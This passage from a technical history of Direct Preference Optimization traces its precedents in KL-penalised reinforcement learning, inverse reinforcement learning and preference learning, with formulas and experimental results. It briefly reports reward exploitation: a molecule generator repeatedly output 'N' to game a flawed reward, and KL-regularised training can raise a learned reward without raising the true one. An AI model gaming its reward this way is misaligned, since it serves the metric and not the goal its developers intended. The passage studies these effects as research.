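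*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as DPO, turned the log-ratio into a practical reward. If an agent first copies an expert and then uses reinforcement learning to optimise a poorly estimated reward, the second stage can destroy what it learned in the first. To avoid this, Watson and colleagues build the reward from the copied policy. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes this reward as the log-ratio of the copied policy to a uniform one, and as a shaped version of the true reward if the copied policy is optimal.

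The copied policy is then already optimal for its reward, so the second stage doesn't start by undoing the first. Solving the problem exactly with the same penalty would therefore return the copied policy unchanged, and any improvement has to come from later changes to the reward or the penalty. Unlike the classifiers of section 6, this approach needs only the expert's data to obtain its initial reward. The 2026 paper adapts it to fine-tune large behaviour models, which are pretrained robot policies.

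### Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, applied the inverse operator to human comparisons. Their paper appeared in May 2023, days before DPO. It concerns robots, and its comparisons are between short segments of behaviour, which can start from different states. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 with probability $\sigma(R_1 - R_2)$, where $R$ is the sum of the rewards in a segment. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) replaces each reward with its expression in terms of $Q$ and $V$:

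$$R = \sum_t\Big[Q(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]\Big].$$

Training on comparisons then adjusts the Q-function directly, with no reward network.

The substitution leaves two problems to solve. First, $V$ has to be the value under the best policy, which changes whenever $Q$ changes. IPL therefore alternates between fitting $Q$ to the comparisons and updating $V$. In one version, it finds $V$ by minimising the average of $e^z - z - 1$ over recorded actions, where $z = (Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

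$$V(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)\big],$$

the soft value with the data-collecting policy $\mu$ as the reference. Once $Q$ and $V$ have settled, IPL trains a policy by imitation, weighting each recorded action by $\exp((Q-V)/\beta)$, as in advantage-weighted regression.

The second problem is that comparisons between segments of the same length can't determine the absolute level of the reward, which affects $Q$. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.1 to each reward raises every Q-value by 10, and the comparisons don't prevent $Q$ from rising without limit. Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on squared rewards, as in IQ-Learn, and prove that the method then finds the best policy for the penalised reward when it can store a separate value for every state and action. Without the penalty, the average score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on one hopping task and from 59.9 to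 4.9 on a walking task. Unlimited rewards later caused problems for DPO too.

The main experiments used 100 to 500 human comparisons on each of eight simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks. Hejna and Sadigh built IPL on implicit Q-learning, an existing method for stored data that replaces the log-sum-exp with a different estimate of $V$. They compared it with methods that first learn a reward and then run implicit Q-learning.

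| Method | Parameters | Average standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer reward model | 2,942,218 | 9.08 |
| LSTM (recurrent) reward model | 508,746 | 13.87 |
| Simple reward network, reimplemented | 348,426 | 8.23 |
| IPL | 278,537 | 4.80 |

IPL scored higher than the transformer version on five of the eight tasks with less than a tenth of its parameters. Hejna and Sadigh report that IPL matched or beat the simple reward network on six tasks, but its average was higher on only two, and the other four count as ties. It also used only 20% fewer parameters than that network. IPL's clearest benefit is that its results vary less from run to run. At about 14,000 parameters, IPL did better than the simple reward network, which needed about 35,000 to begin to match it.

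These results support the claim that a separate reward network is unnecessary, but IPL is still a reinforcement learning method that trains a Q-function, a value function and a policy. Its implicit reward keeps changing as the policy improves, which sometimes makes training unstable.

DPO avoids the loop because it treats each response as a single action. There is no next state, so $Q$ equals the reward, and the rest follows as in section 1. Hejna and Sadigh derive DPO from IPL this way in an appendix to a later version of their paper, and describe the two methods as concurrent. The derivation therefore shows how close the methods are, but it isn't a precedent for DPO.

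### Inverse Q-learning for text

If a language model's logits serve as Q-values, as in section 5, IQ-Learn's loss for stored demonstrations is the usual next-token loss plus a penalty on $\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2$. The penalty links the logits at one token to those at the next.

*SequenceMatch* (2023) applied imitation learning of this kind to language models a month after DPO. Ordinary training teaches a model to continue texts from the dataset, but not what to do once its own output has drifted away from them, so each mistake can make the next more likely. *SequenceMatch* instead compares the distribution of generated texts with that of the dataset, and recommends a form of the chi-squared divergence for this.

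*SequenceMatch* also adds a backspace action. In IQ-Learn's three-state test, the agent could recover by returning to a familiar state, but a model that can only append tokens cannot go back. With backspace, it can delete a token that led to unfamiliar text. The method needs no adversarial training or architectural changes, and it improved on ordinary training in tests of text generation and arithmetic. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continued this line of work and cites both IQ-Learn and IPL.

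Other researchers have looked for rewards in existing models. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Li and colleagues proved in 2025 that the logits of a model trained on next-token prediction are the optimal Q-function of an offline inverse reinforcement learning problem. Applying the inverse soft Bellman operator to these logits gives an "endogenous reward" for every token. The proof assumes that the training text consists of nearly optimal expert demonstrations, which seems implausible for most text on the internet.

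Even under this assumption, the logits don't determine the token rewards, because adding a constant to all the logits at a position doesn't change the next-token training loss (see section 5). *LC-ERD* (2026) concludes from a similar proof that the logits "are inherently the soft Q-functions", on the grounds that both problems have the same set of solutions. But that set includes all of these shifted logits, which is the ambiguity Kang found in IQ-Learn.

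The reference policy in the three-response example from section 1 shows the effect. If the logits are the log-probabilities, every soft value is zero. Response A then gets a reward of −0.223 for its first token, *p*, and −0.470 for the next token. Adding 1 to all the logits after *p* changes these rewards to −1.223 and 0.530, so the first token goes from having the higher reward of the two to having a much lower one.

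Both versions give response A a total of −0.693, the logarithm of its probability of 0.5. Without discounting, the endogenous rewards of any complete response add up to its log-probability plus a constant for the prompt. This reward therefore ranks responses to the same prompt by how likely the model was to write them. In the example, A ranks first because it is the most probable, although C has the highest true reward.

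*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) reports that, in open-ended writing, training a model to maximise an endogenous reward pushes it towards trivial, predictable text. The proposed correction combines a specialist model, fine-tuned on good examples of the desired writing, with a generalist model, and adjusts the result according to each token's probability. The reward therefore depends on a second model again, as in DPO's log-ratio, where the reference policy keeps a response from earning a high reward merely because it was likely from the start.

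## 2011 to early 2023: KL penalties in language models, and preferences without a reward

The reference policy came to text generation from control theory. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers adopted the KL penalty from Todorov's line of work and made it standard in training language models. Other researchers had been learning policies from comparisons, without a conventional reward function, since 2011, and DPO combined the two approaches.

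### KL control for melodies

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, started from a neural network that had learned from 30,000 songs to write melodies one note at a time. It repeated itself badly, and 63% of its notes belonged to excessive repetitions. They wanted to correct it with rewards for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key, without losing what it had learned from real songs. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the network as the reference policy and set out to maximise

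$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[r(\tau)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tau$ is a complete melody. Multiplying by $c$ gives the KL-regularised objective with $\beta = c$. Jaques and colleagues credited the idea to KL control, including Todorov's work.

They solved the problem one note at a time. In the version based on G-learning, the best policy is $\pi^\ast(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp(G(s,a))$, where $G$ is the soft Q-function divided by $c$. The normalising sum has only 38 terms, one for each symbol that can come next, so a computer can calculate it exactly, unlike the sum over all possible melodies. They halved the weight of later rewards at each step, which means the notes' log-ratios would not have added up to the melody's total reward.

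The excessive repetitions almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the melodies from all three versions of the method to the original network's. A network trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. The original network gave that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, no better than random choice among 38 symbols. In a second experiment, on drug-like molecules, the penalty didn't prevent the model from exploiting a flawed reward. The model repeatedly produced the one-letter molecule "N" until Jaques and colleagues added penalties for very short outputs.

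### Two formulas in one paper

Ziegler and colleagues followed this work when they added the penalty to GPT-2 in 2019. Training runs with the same $\beta$ ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, such as 10 when training for positive-sounding text. They could use sampling to estimate the optimal policy's reward only when the divergence was small, because the number of samples needed grows roughly as the exponential of the divergence. A divergence of 10 would require about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, continuations for a single prompt.

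Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the two-stage method to summaries of Reddit posts, with 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Their description of the method contains two formulas a few paragraphs apart. The first is the loss for the reward model, and the second is the score that PPO maximises:

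$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The subtracted term in $R$ is DPO's implicit reward. At the optimal policy, $R$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response to a prompt. The subtracted term therefore equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect the first formula. Stiennon and colleagues used the formulas in separate stages, with a reward model, a policy and a value network of equal size.

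It is less clear how much the penalty itself contributes. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. They can raise the learned reward at a given divergence without raising the true reward. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) makes the penalty depend on how certain the pretrained model was about each token, and reports better results on addition problems than with the standard penalty. DPO depends on the penalty more than PPO does because, without it, the optimal policy would always choose the best response and so reveal little about the reward (see section 4).

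### The optimum as a target distribution

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, began with requirements on a model's output as a whole. For example, half of all texts might have to mention a female character. Among the distributions that meet the requirements, they looked for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. If $\phi(y)$ lists the relevant features of a text, the solution is

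$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(\lambda\cdot\phi(y)\big).$$

This is the formula of Boularias and colleagues, except that a developer's requirements replace the averages from demonstrations. If 10% of the original model's texts mention a female character and the target is 50%, then $\lambda = \log 9 = 2.197$. Each such text becomes nine times as likely as before, relative to the other texts.

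The formula can be used to score texts but not to generate them, so Khalifa and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the target. They sampled texts from a proposal model $q$ and raised the log-probability of each one with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\lambda\cdot\phi)/q$. This weight omits $1/Z$, which would scale every update by the same factor, like a change of learning rate. They also remarked that one can compute the ratio $p(y)/p(y')$ for two texts without knowing $Z$, but not $p(y)$ itself. Step 3 of DPO's derivation, two and a half years later, uses the same cancellation. Khalifa and colleagues had no human choices to apply it to, since $\lambda$ already specified the target.

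When the model answers prompts, each prompt has its own $Z(x)$, and leaving it out would give different prompts different learning rates. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) describes the sum $Z(x)$ as the only term that remains difficult to evaluate. The method estimates it by sampling several responses to each prompt and averaging the ratio of the unnormalised target probability to the model's probability.

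Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, brought reinforcement learning from human feedback into the same framework. The target is the closed-form optimum $\pi^\ast$, and PPO with a penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\ast)$. $Z$ drops out of the gradient because it contributes only a constant times the average of $\nabla\log\pi$, which is zero. Go and colleagues also tried other divergences, for which they estimated $Z$ by sampling. All of them have the same minimum in theory, but a network that can't represent the target exactly may learn a different policy depending on which divergence it minimises. In a test on positive-sounding text, PPO's divergence gave the highest scores but less varied text. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric, gave a better balance across their tasks.

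That test contained both logit models that DPO combines. The reward was $\log\phi(y)$, where $\phi$ is a classifier's probability that a text is positive. Go and colleagues noted that this reward describes a judge who chooses among several texts with probabilities proportional to $\phi$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\phi^{10}$, so $\phi$ determines both the judge's choices and the best policy. Go and colleagues started with a known $\phi$ and looked for the policy, whereas DPO starts with only the choices.

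### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain the purpose of the penalty in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, even if the reward is perfect, which they call distribution collapse. With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, where the reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $\pi^\ast$ is the posterior. Training with the penalty is then variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by minimising a KL divergence.

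This interpretation separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. A developer can fine-tune a model towards the posterior or filter samples from the unchanged model. It also distinguishes failures caused by a bad target from those caused by a bad approximation of the target.

Korbak and colleagues then argued that reinforcement learning isn't an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models, because maximising reward without the KL term ruins the text and Khalifa's method works without reinforcement learning. But their mathematics shows that the Bayesian and KL-penalised reinforcement learning descriptions are equivalent, which is a weaker reason for rejecting one of them than they suggested. The Bayesian description is also awkward in Go's test. If $\phi$ is the probability that a judge calls a text positive, the posterior after one positive verdict is proportional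 to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\phi$. The target at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore corresponds to ten independent positive verdicts, although there was only one classifier. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their account gives little guidance on such settings of $\beta$.

The equivalence is undisputed. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it again and notes that researchers working on control as inference, including Levine in 2018, already knew it.

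### Why the formula ran in one direction

All these researchers started with a reward, whether from rules, a classifier or a fitted reward model, and looked for a policy. Recovering a single response's reward from a policy would have required $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is hard to estimate by sampling. In the three-response example from section 1, its true value at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1.839, but estimates that each use one reference sample average only 0.9, because the logarithm of a noisy estimate tends to be too low. With real prompts, the responses that dominate the sum in $Z(x)$ may never appear in the sample. A reward model returns a score in one pass, so anyone who already had one had little reason to calculate rewards from the policy.

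However, the sum is an obstacle only for single responses. It cancels when two responses are compared, which follows from Khalifa's remark about ratios, and Stiennon's data consisted of pairs.

### Learning policies from comparisons

In 2011, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had a robot demonstrate a series of policies while an expert ranked them. From the rankings, their algorithm learned a function that scored entire behaviours, instead of inferring a reward for each step. It then used this function, which was still separate from the policy, to search for a higher-scoring policy to demonstrate next.

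In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli put the policy into the choice model. Their expert compares short runs of two policies from the same starting state. The model assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the run that looks more like it. The probability of each answer then depends on the target policy's parameters, and Bayes' rule turns the answers into a distribution over those parameters. In step 4 of DPO's derivation, the choice probability also depends on the policy, but the score is a log-ratio rather than the similarity between runs, which has no connection to a KL-regularised objective.

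Two methods from spring 2023 scored a response by the language model's own log-probability. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, averaged it over the tokens of the response:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

For every pair of responses that the model scores in the wrong order, RRHF's loss adds the difference between their scores. A second term trains the model to imitate the best response. Yuan and colleagues wrote that the trained model can serve as both a text generator and a reward model, although in their experiments a separate reward model supplied the rankings. Human judges preferred RRHF's responses to PPO's in 27 cases, preferred PPO's in 25, and had no preference in 48. The trained model's average reward was close to that of the best of four sampled responses, which suggests that it mainly learned to imitate the best sample.

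RRHF has no reference policy. Yuan and colleagues argued that it doesn't need a KL term because sampling takes place before training. But a KL penalty restrains the trained model, which can drift regardless of where its data came from. In RRHF, only the imitation term limits that drift.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, published in the same month as DPO, used the full log-probability and a margin $\delta$, which they set to 1:

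$$\max\big(0,\;\delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x).$$

The last term rewards the model for imitating a good summary, in place of a KL penalty. In the main version, an 11-billion-parameter ranking model compares summaries sampled from the text generator as it was before this training. A 770-million-parameter generator trained this way was preferred to Stiennon's 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of human comparisons. Its summaries were slightly longer, and at equal length the two models performed about equally well.

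The "direct" version of SLiC-HF trains on the human comparisons themselves, with no ranking or reward model. When scored by the ranking model, its summaries beat human-written ones 83% of the time, compared with 86% for the best version with sampling. But its summaries kept getting longer as training continued, and Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to decide which checkpoint to keep. They suspected that the summaries grew longer because the model was trained on summaries written by other models.

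Neither loss measures how strongly people prefer one response to another. The table shows the difference in scores that minimises each loss, without the imitation terms, when many people compare the same two responses.

| Method | Score of a response | Best difference if 73% prefer the first | Best difference if 99% prefer the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Average log-probability per token | 0 | 0 |
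| SLiC-HF | Log-probability | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | $\beta$ times the log-ratio | 1 | 4.6 |

RRHF avoids conflicting labels by taking its rankings from a reward model, but then any difference in the right direction gives zero loss. Only the logistic loss recovers the difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model.

Leaving out the reference policy also changes the result. In the three-response example, 73% of people prefer C to A. SLiC-HF's margin is satisfied when C is 2.72 times as likely as A. The KL-regularised optimum at $\beta = 1$ makes C only 1.09 times as likely as A, because A was 2.5 times as likely as C under the reference policy.

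### What remained to be done

In spring 2023, researchers had yet to replace $r$ in Stiennon's comparison loss with the log-ratio from the penalty and notice that the unknown $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels within each pair. Doing so would give direct methods a score derived from the KL-regularised objective and make the second stage of the two-stage method unnecessary. That May, Inverse Preference Learning made a related substitution for robots, using a Q-function instead of the log-ratio.

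It was also uncertain whether training a language model this way, without generating new text, could match PPO. The direct version of SLiC-HF gave some reason for doubt, because its summaries kept getting longer.

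## May 2023: what DPO added

DPO put the log-ratio from the KL penalty into the comparison loss, a substitution that was still missing in spring 2023. Rafailov and colleagues called this a change of variables because it turns a loss over reward functions into a loss over policies.

### The theorem

Rafailov and colleagues proved that a policy's log-ratios can represent any human preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, so under that model DPO is as general as the two-stage method. This needed proof because a reward network can output any numbers, but a policy's log-ratios can't all vary independently, since its probabilities must sum to one.

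They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. The theorem assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. Every class of equivalent rewards then contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. To find it, take any reward $r$ in the class, with optimal policy $\pi_r$, and subtract the normalising term:

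$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The second equality is step 2 of DPO's derivation. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the response, $r'$ is equivalent to $r$.

Each class contains exactly one such reward. Suppose two equivalent rewards differ by $f(x)$ and are the log-ratios of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Then $\pi'(y\mid x) = \pi(y\mid x)\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Summing over all responses gives $1 = \exp(f(x)/\beta)$, so $f(x)$ is zero and the two rewards are the same.

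In the three-response example from section 1, the rewards 1, 0 and 2 are equivalent to 6, 5 and 7. The normalising term $\log Z$ is 1.143 for the first set and 6.143 for the second. Subtracting it leaves −0.143, −1.143 and 0.857 in both cases.

The result also covers rankings of several responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of softmax choices. The person picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. All the responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels from the probability of each choice.

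The theorem is a normalisation result, like the anchors that economists use in section 2. They fix the reward of one action, and developers of reward models often shift the scores so that their average is zero. DPO selects the reward that satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) = 1,$$

which makes the soft value of every prompt zero. With this normalisation, the optimal policy is simply $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and nobody has to compute a sum over all responses.

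The theorem follows from step 2 by moving one term to the other side, so it is less deep than its prominence in the paper suggests. It also allows $\pi$ to be any distribution, but a particular neural network may be unable to represent the one required, although a reward network is also limited in what it can represent.

Rafailov and colleagues also used the normalisation to explain why PPO can be unstable. A large score shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't change the best policy, but it makes PPO's updates noisier. Developers remove this shared part approximately, either with a learned value network or by subtracting the score of a human-written response. With DPO's normalised reward, the score minus the KL penalty is exactly zero for every response at the optimal policy. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment in the paper isolates this effect.

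### Experiments

The first experiment used a known reward, supplied by a sentiment classifier. GPT-2-large had to continue IMDb film reviews so that they sounded positive. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and formed all six pairs, marking the more positive text in each pair as chosen. They made 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods at different settings, and every 100 steps they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

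DPO reached the highest reward at every KL divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly, although DPO was trained only on labels showing which text was more positive. DPO and PPO have the same objective, so a perfect optimiser for either would reach the same frontier. The gap therefore shows that DPO was easier to optimise than these implementations of PPO.

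The second experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the Reddit summaries and human comparisons from the 2020 work by Stiennon and colleagues. With each method at its best sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the generated text is, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the model before preference training, while DPO's changed much less.

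In a direct comparison of the two methods, people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its judging instructions mentioned conciseness, but only 47% when they didn't. Rafailov and colleagues used the instructions that mentioned conciseness for their main results because the resulting judgments agreed better with the human win rates.

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. Among the computationally efficient methods, only DPO produced responses that GPT-4 rated better than the chosen responses in the dataset. DPO did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. They found no setting at which a publicly available PPO model beat the base model, so they used the best of 128 responses as a rough substitute for PPO.

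They then tested the models trained to summarise Reddit posts on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and DPO kept its lead over PPO. GPT-4 usually preferred the human-written summaries, but at a temperature of zero it chose DPO's 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%.

A simpler baseline raised the log-probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones, without DPO's per-example weights. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. DPO's weights prevent such runaway updates by shrinking as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's. The reference probabilities are constants, so the gradient of a log-ratio is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$, and the reference policy affects the update only through the weights.

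These experiments showed that DPO, with very little tuning, could match PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They left open how it would behave with much larger models. Rafailov and colleagues also wondered whether a slight fall in dialogue performance late in training was a sign of over-optimisation.

### The paper's citations

For the closed-form optimum, the revised paper by Rafailov and colleagues cites advantage-weighted regression, Peters and Schaal's reward-weighted regression, and two papers on language models by Korbak, Go and their colleagues. For the KL-regularised objective, it cites Jaques and colleagues, who had credited Todorov's work. Its discussion of PPO cites Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as probabilistic inference.

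The reference list includes no work by Ziebart, Haarnoja, Fu, Garg, Uchibe, Todorov, Boularias or Nachum. It includes John Schulman's PPO paper but not his 2017 paper with Chen and Abbeel on soft Q-learning.

Unfamiliarity can't explain all these omissions. Chelsea Finn and Stefano Ermon both co-wrote the DPO paper and supervised the project. Finn had led the 2016 paper that connected maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with adversarial networks, and Ermon had co-written the papers on generative adversarial imitation learning and IQ-Learn.

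The statement of author contributions suggests how the group arrived at the method. Archit Sharma started a discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO. Rafailov proposed token-level reward models in discussions with Eric Mitchell, then derived the DPO objective. This account fits the citations, since two of the four sources for the closed form are papers on weighted regression. The group could have derived DPO from these sources without using inverse reinforcement learning.

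A year later, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, again including Finn, described the closed form as "well-known" and cited Ziebart's 2008 paper and Levine's tutorial for it. They also discussed IQ-Learn, path consistency learning, coherent imitation and Inverse Preference Learning, and pointed out that these methods still needed a reinforcement learning loop.

The new citations were still incomplete. Ziebart's 2008 formula has no reference policy, so Todorov's work or that of Boularias and colleagues would have been a closer match. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also credited IQ-Learn with first mapping Q-functions to rewards in this way, although the IQ-Learn paper cited Dvijotham and Todorov's similar 2010 method.

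None of this makes the original credit for step 1 wrong. The more serious omission is that the DPO paper cites no earlier version of step 2, which it presents as part of its "key insight".

### Contrastive preference learning

The first of three later derivations, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, October 2023), started from a different model of human choice. Many methods for robots assume that people prefer the segment of behaviour with the higher total reward. But if a robot earns a reward only at its goal, two segments that don't reach the goal have equal totals, even if the robot moved towards it in one and away from it in the other. Hejna and colleagues therefore assume that people judge regret, meaning how much worse each action was than acting optimally.

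In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the negative of this regret is the optimal advantage, $A^\ast(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The soft policy formula, which they credit to Ziebart, gives $A^\ast(s,a) = \beta\log\pi^\ast(a\mid s)$ when there is an entropy bonus and no reference policy. Substituting this into the choice model gives the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+) - \beta\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\right)\right],$$

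where the plus sign marks the chosen segment and the minus sign the rejected one. The values don't have to cancel, because each advantage already has its own state's value subtracted. The segments can therefore start in different states.

The token version of the three-response example shows how the two choice models differ. After the token *p*, writing A earns 1 and the soft value is 0.729, so the advantage is 0.271. After *q*, only C is possible, so writing it earns 2 but has an advantage of zero. People prefer C to A 73% of the time if they judge total reward, but prefer A 57% of the time if they judge regret.

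Without discounting, both models give the same answer for complete responses to the same prompt. This follows from the path formula in section 3. Hejna and colleagues describe DPO as the special case in which both segments start in the same state and contain one action each. Including a reference policy changes the advantage to $\beta\log(\pi^\ast/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this KL-regularised version.

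Hejna and colleagues proved that their method finds the optimal policy when the regret model is correct and comparisons are unlimited. With limited data, many policies can fit equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. They therefore give the rejected segment less weight in the loss, so that policies closer to the recorded behaviour have a lower loss.

"Contrastive Preference Learning" tested its method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison per segment and direct access to the robot's state, the method beat a baseline that learns a reward and then runs implicit Q-learning on five of the six tasks. When learning from images, it took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for the baseline. However, a program generated the preferences from estimated regret, which favours a method that assumes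 preferences reflect regret. On four datasets with real human preferences, contrastive preference learning scored higher than the same baseline on three but much lower on the fourth, with 48.3 against 71.6.

### DPO as a Q-function

In 2024, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues returned to the ordinary reward model and derived DPO one token at a time, using the cancellation along a path described in section 3. They also proved that token-level reward functions and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one to one.

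IQ-Learn's version of this result required a discount factor below one. Text generation doesn't require this, because every response ends and generation never returns to an earlier state. If two reward functions differ, working backwards from the ends of all possible responses leads to a first token where they differ. All rewards after that token are the same, so the next soft value is also the same. The Q-value is the token's reward plus that soft value and a reference term that is the same in both cases, so the two Q-values must differ. Two different reward functions therefore can't have the same optimal Q-function. Conversely, subtracting the next soft value and the reference term from any Q-function gives the rewards.

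"From r to Q*" extended DPO's theorem to token-level rewards. Two such reward functions are equivalent if they differ by reward shaping, and each equivalence class contains one that equals the token's log-ratio. With enough comparisons of complete responses, DPO can therefore learn the best policy for any token-level reward, though not the token-level reward itself (see section 4).

The derivation also gives a new interpretation of searching for a likely response, as search with a value function. Suppose a search maximises reward plus $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the next few tokens, plus the soft value of the state they lead to. By the log-ratio identity, this total equals the starting state's soft value plus $\beta$ times the log-probability of those tokens under the optimal policy. The starting value is the same for every continuation, so the search selects the most probable one.

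Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several likely partial texts at each step instead of one. On 256 Reddit posts, five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The improvement supports the theory for short searches, and the decline suggests that the learned policy wasn't accurate enough for longer ones.

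They also edited a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The model's token log-ratios picked out both errors, although it had learned only from judgements of whole summaries. The paper contains a few such examples, which are encouraging but don't measure how often the method works.

### Exploratory preference optimisation

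The derivations so far describe the optimal policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, found a formula for policies that are not yet optimal. Let $f(s,a)$ be any estimate of the soft Q-function, $V_f$ the soft value calculated from it, and $\pi_f$ the corresponding policy. For a complete response $\tau$ to a prompt $x$,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_f(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = r(\tau) - V_f(x) + \sum_t\Big[f(s_t,a_t) - r(s_t,a_t) - V_f(s_{t+1})\Big].$$

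Each term in the last sum is a Bellman error, the gap between an estimated Q-value and the value implied by the next state. The errors are zero at the optimal policy, so only Todorov's path formula remains. When DPO fits the log-ratios to human choices, it therefore reduces the sum of these errors along each response, but the comparisons don't constrain each error separately.

The formula requires deterministic transitions. Xie and colleagues believe that DPO's loss is unsuitable for random transitions without changes, because they add the element of chance described in section 4 to a path's log-ratio.

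They used their analysis to improve online DPO, in which the current model keeps writing responses for new comparisons. They proved that when $\beta$ is small, online DPO can stay far from the best policy for $\tfrac12\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds, even on some problems with only two possible responses. At $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds. This happens because the model can't learn about a good response that it almost never writes.

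Their method compares one response from the current model with one from the reference model in each round. It also adds a term to DPO's loss that lowers the probability of responses already sampled from the reference model, leaving more probability for new ones. Under their assumptions, this removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$.

After three rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 29.35 on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark with the method and 27.33 with repeated DPO. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by three or four points on these benchmarks, so the experimental result is weaker than the theoretical one.

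### The four steps and their precedents

These three derivations came after DPO, so they are not precedents, but they show that DPO could be derived from the older theory in a few steps. Deriving contrastive preference learning takes only one substitution into a choice model, using a formula Ziebart published in 2010.

The table shows which of the four steps each earlier work covers. It leaves out the policy-search methods compared in section 3. "Uniform" means the work covers a step only for a uniform reference policy or the equivalent entropy bonus.

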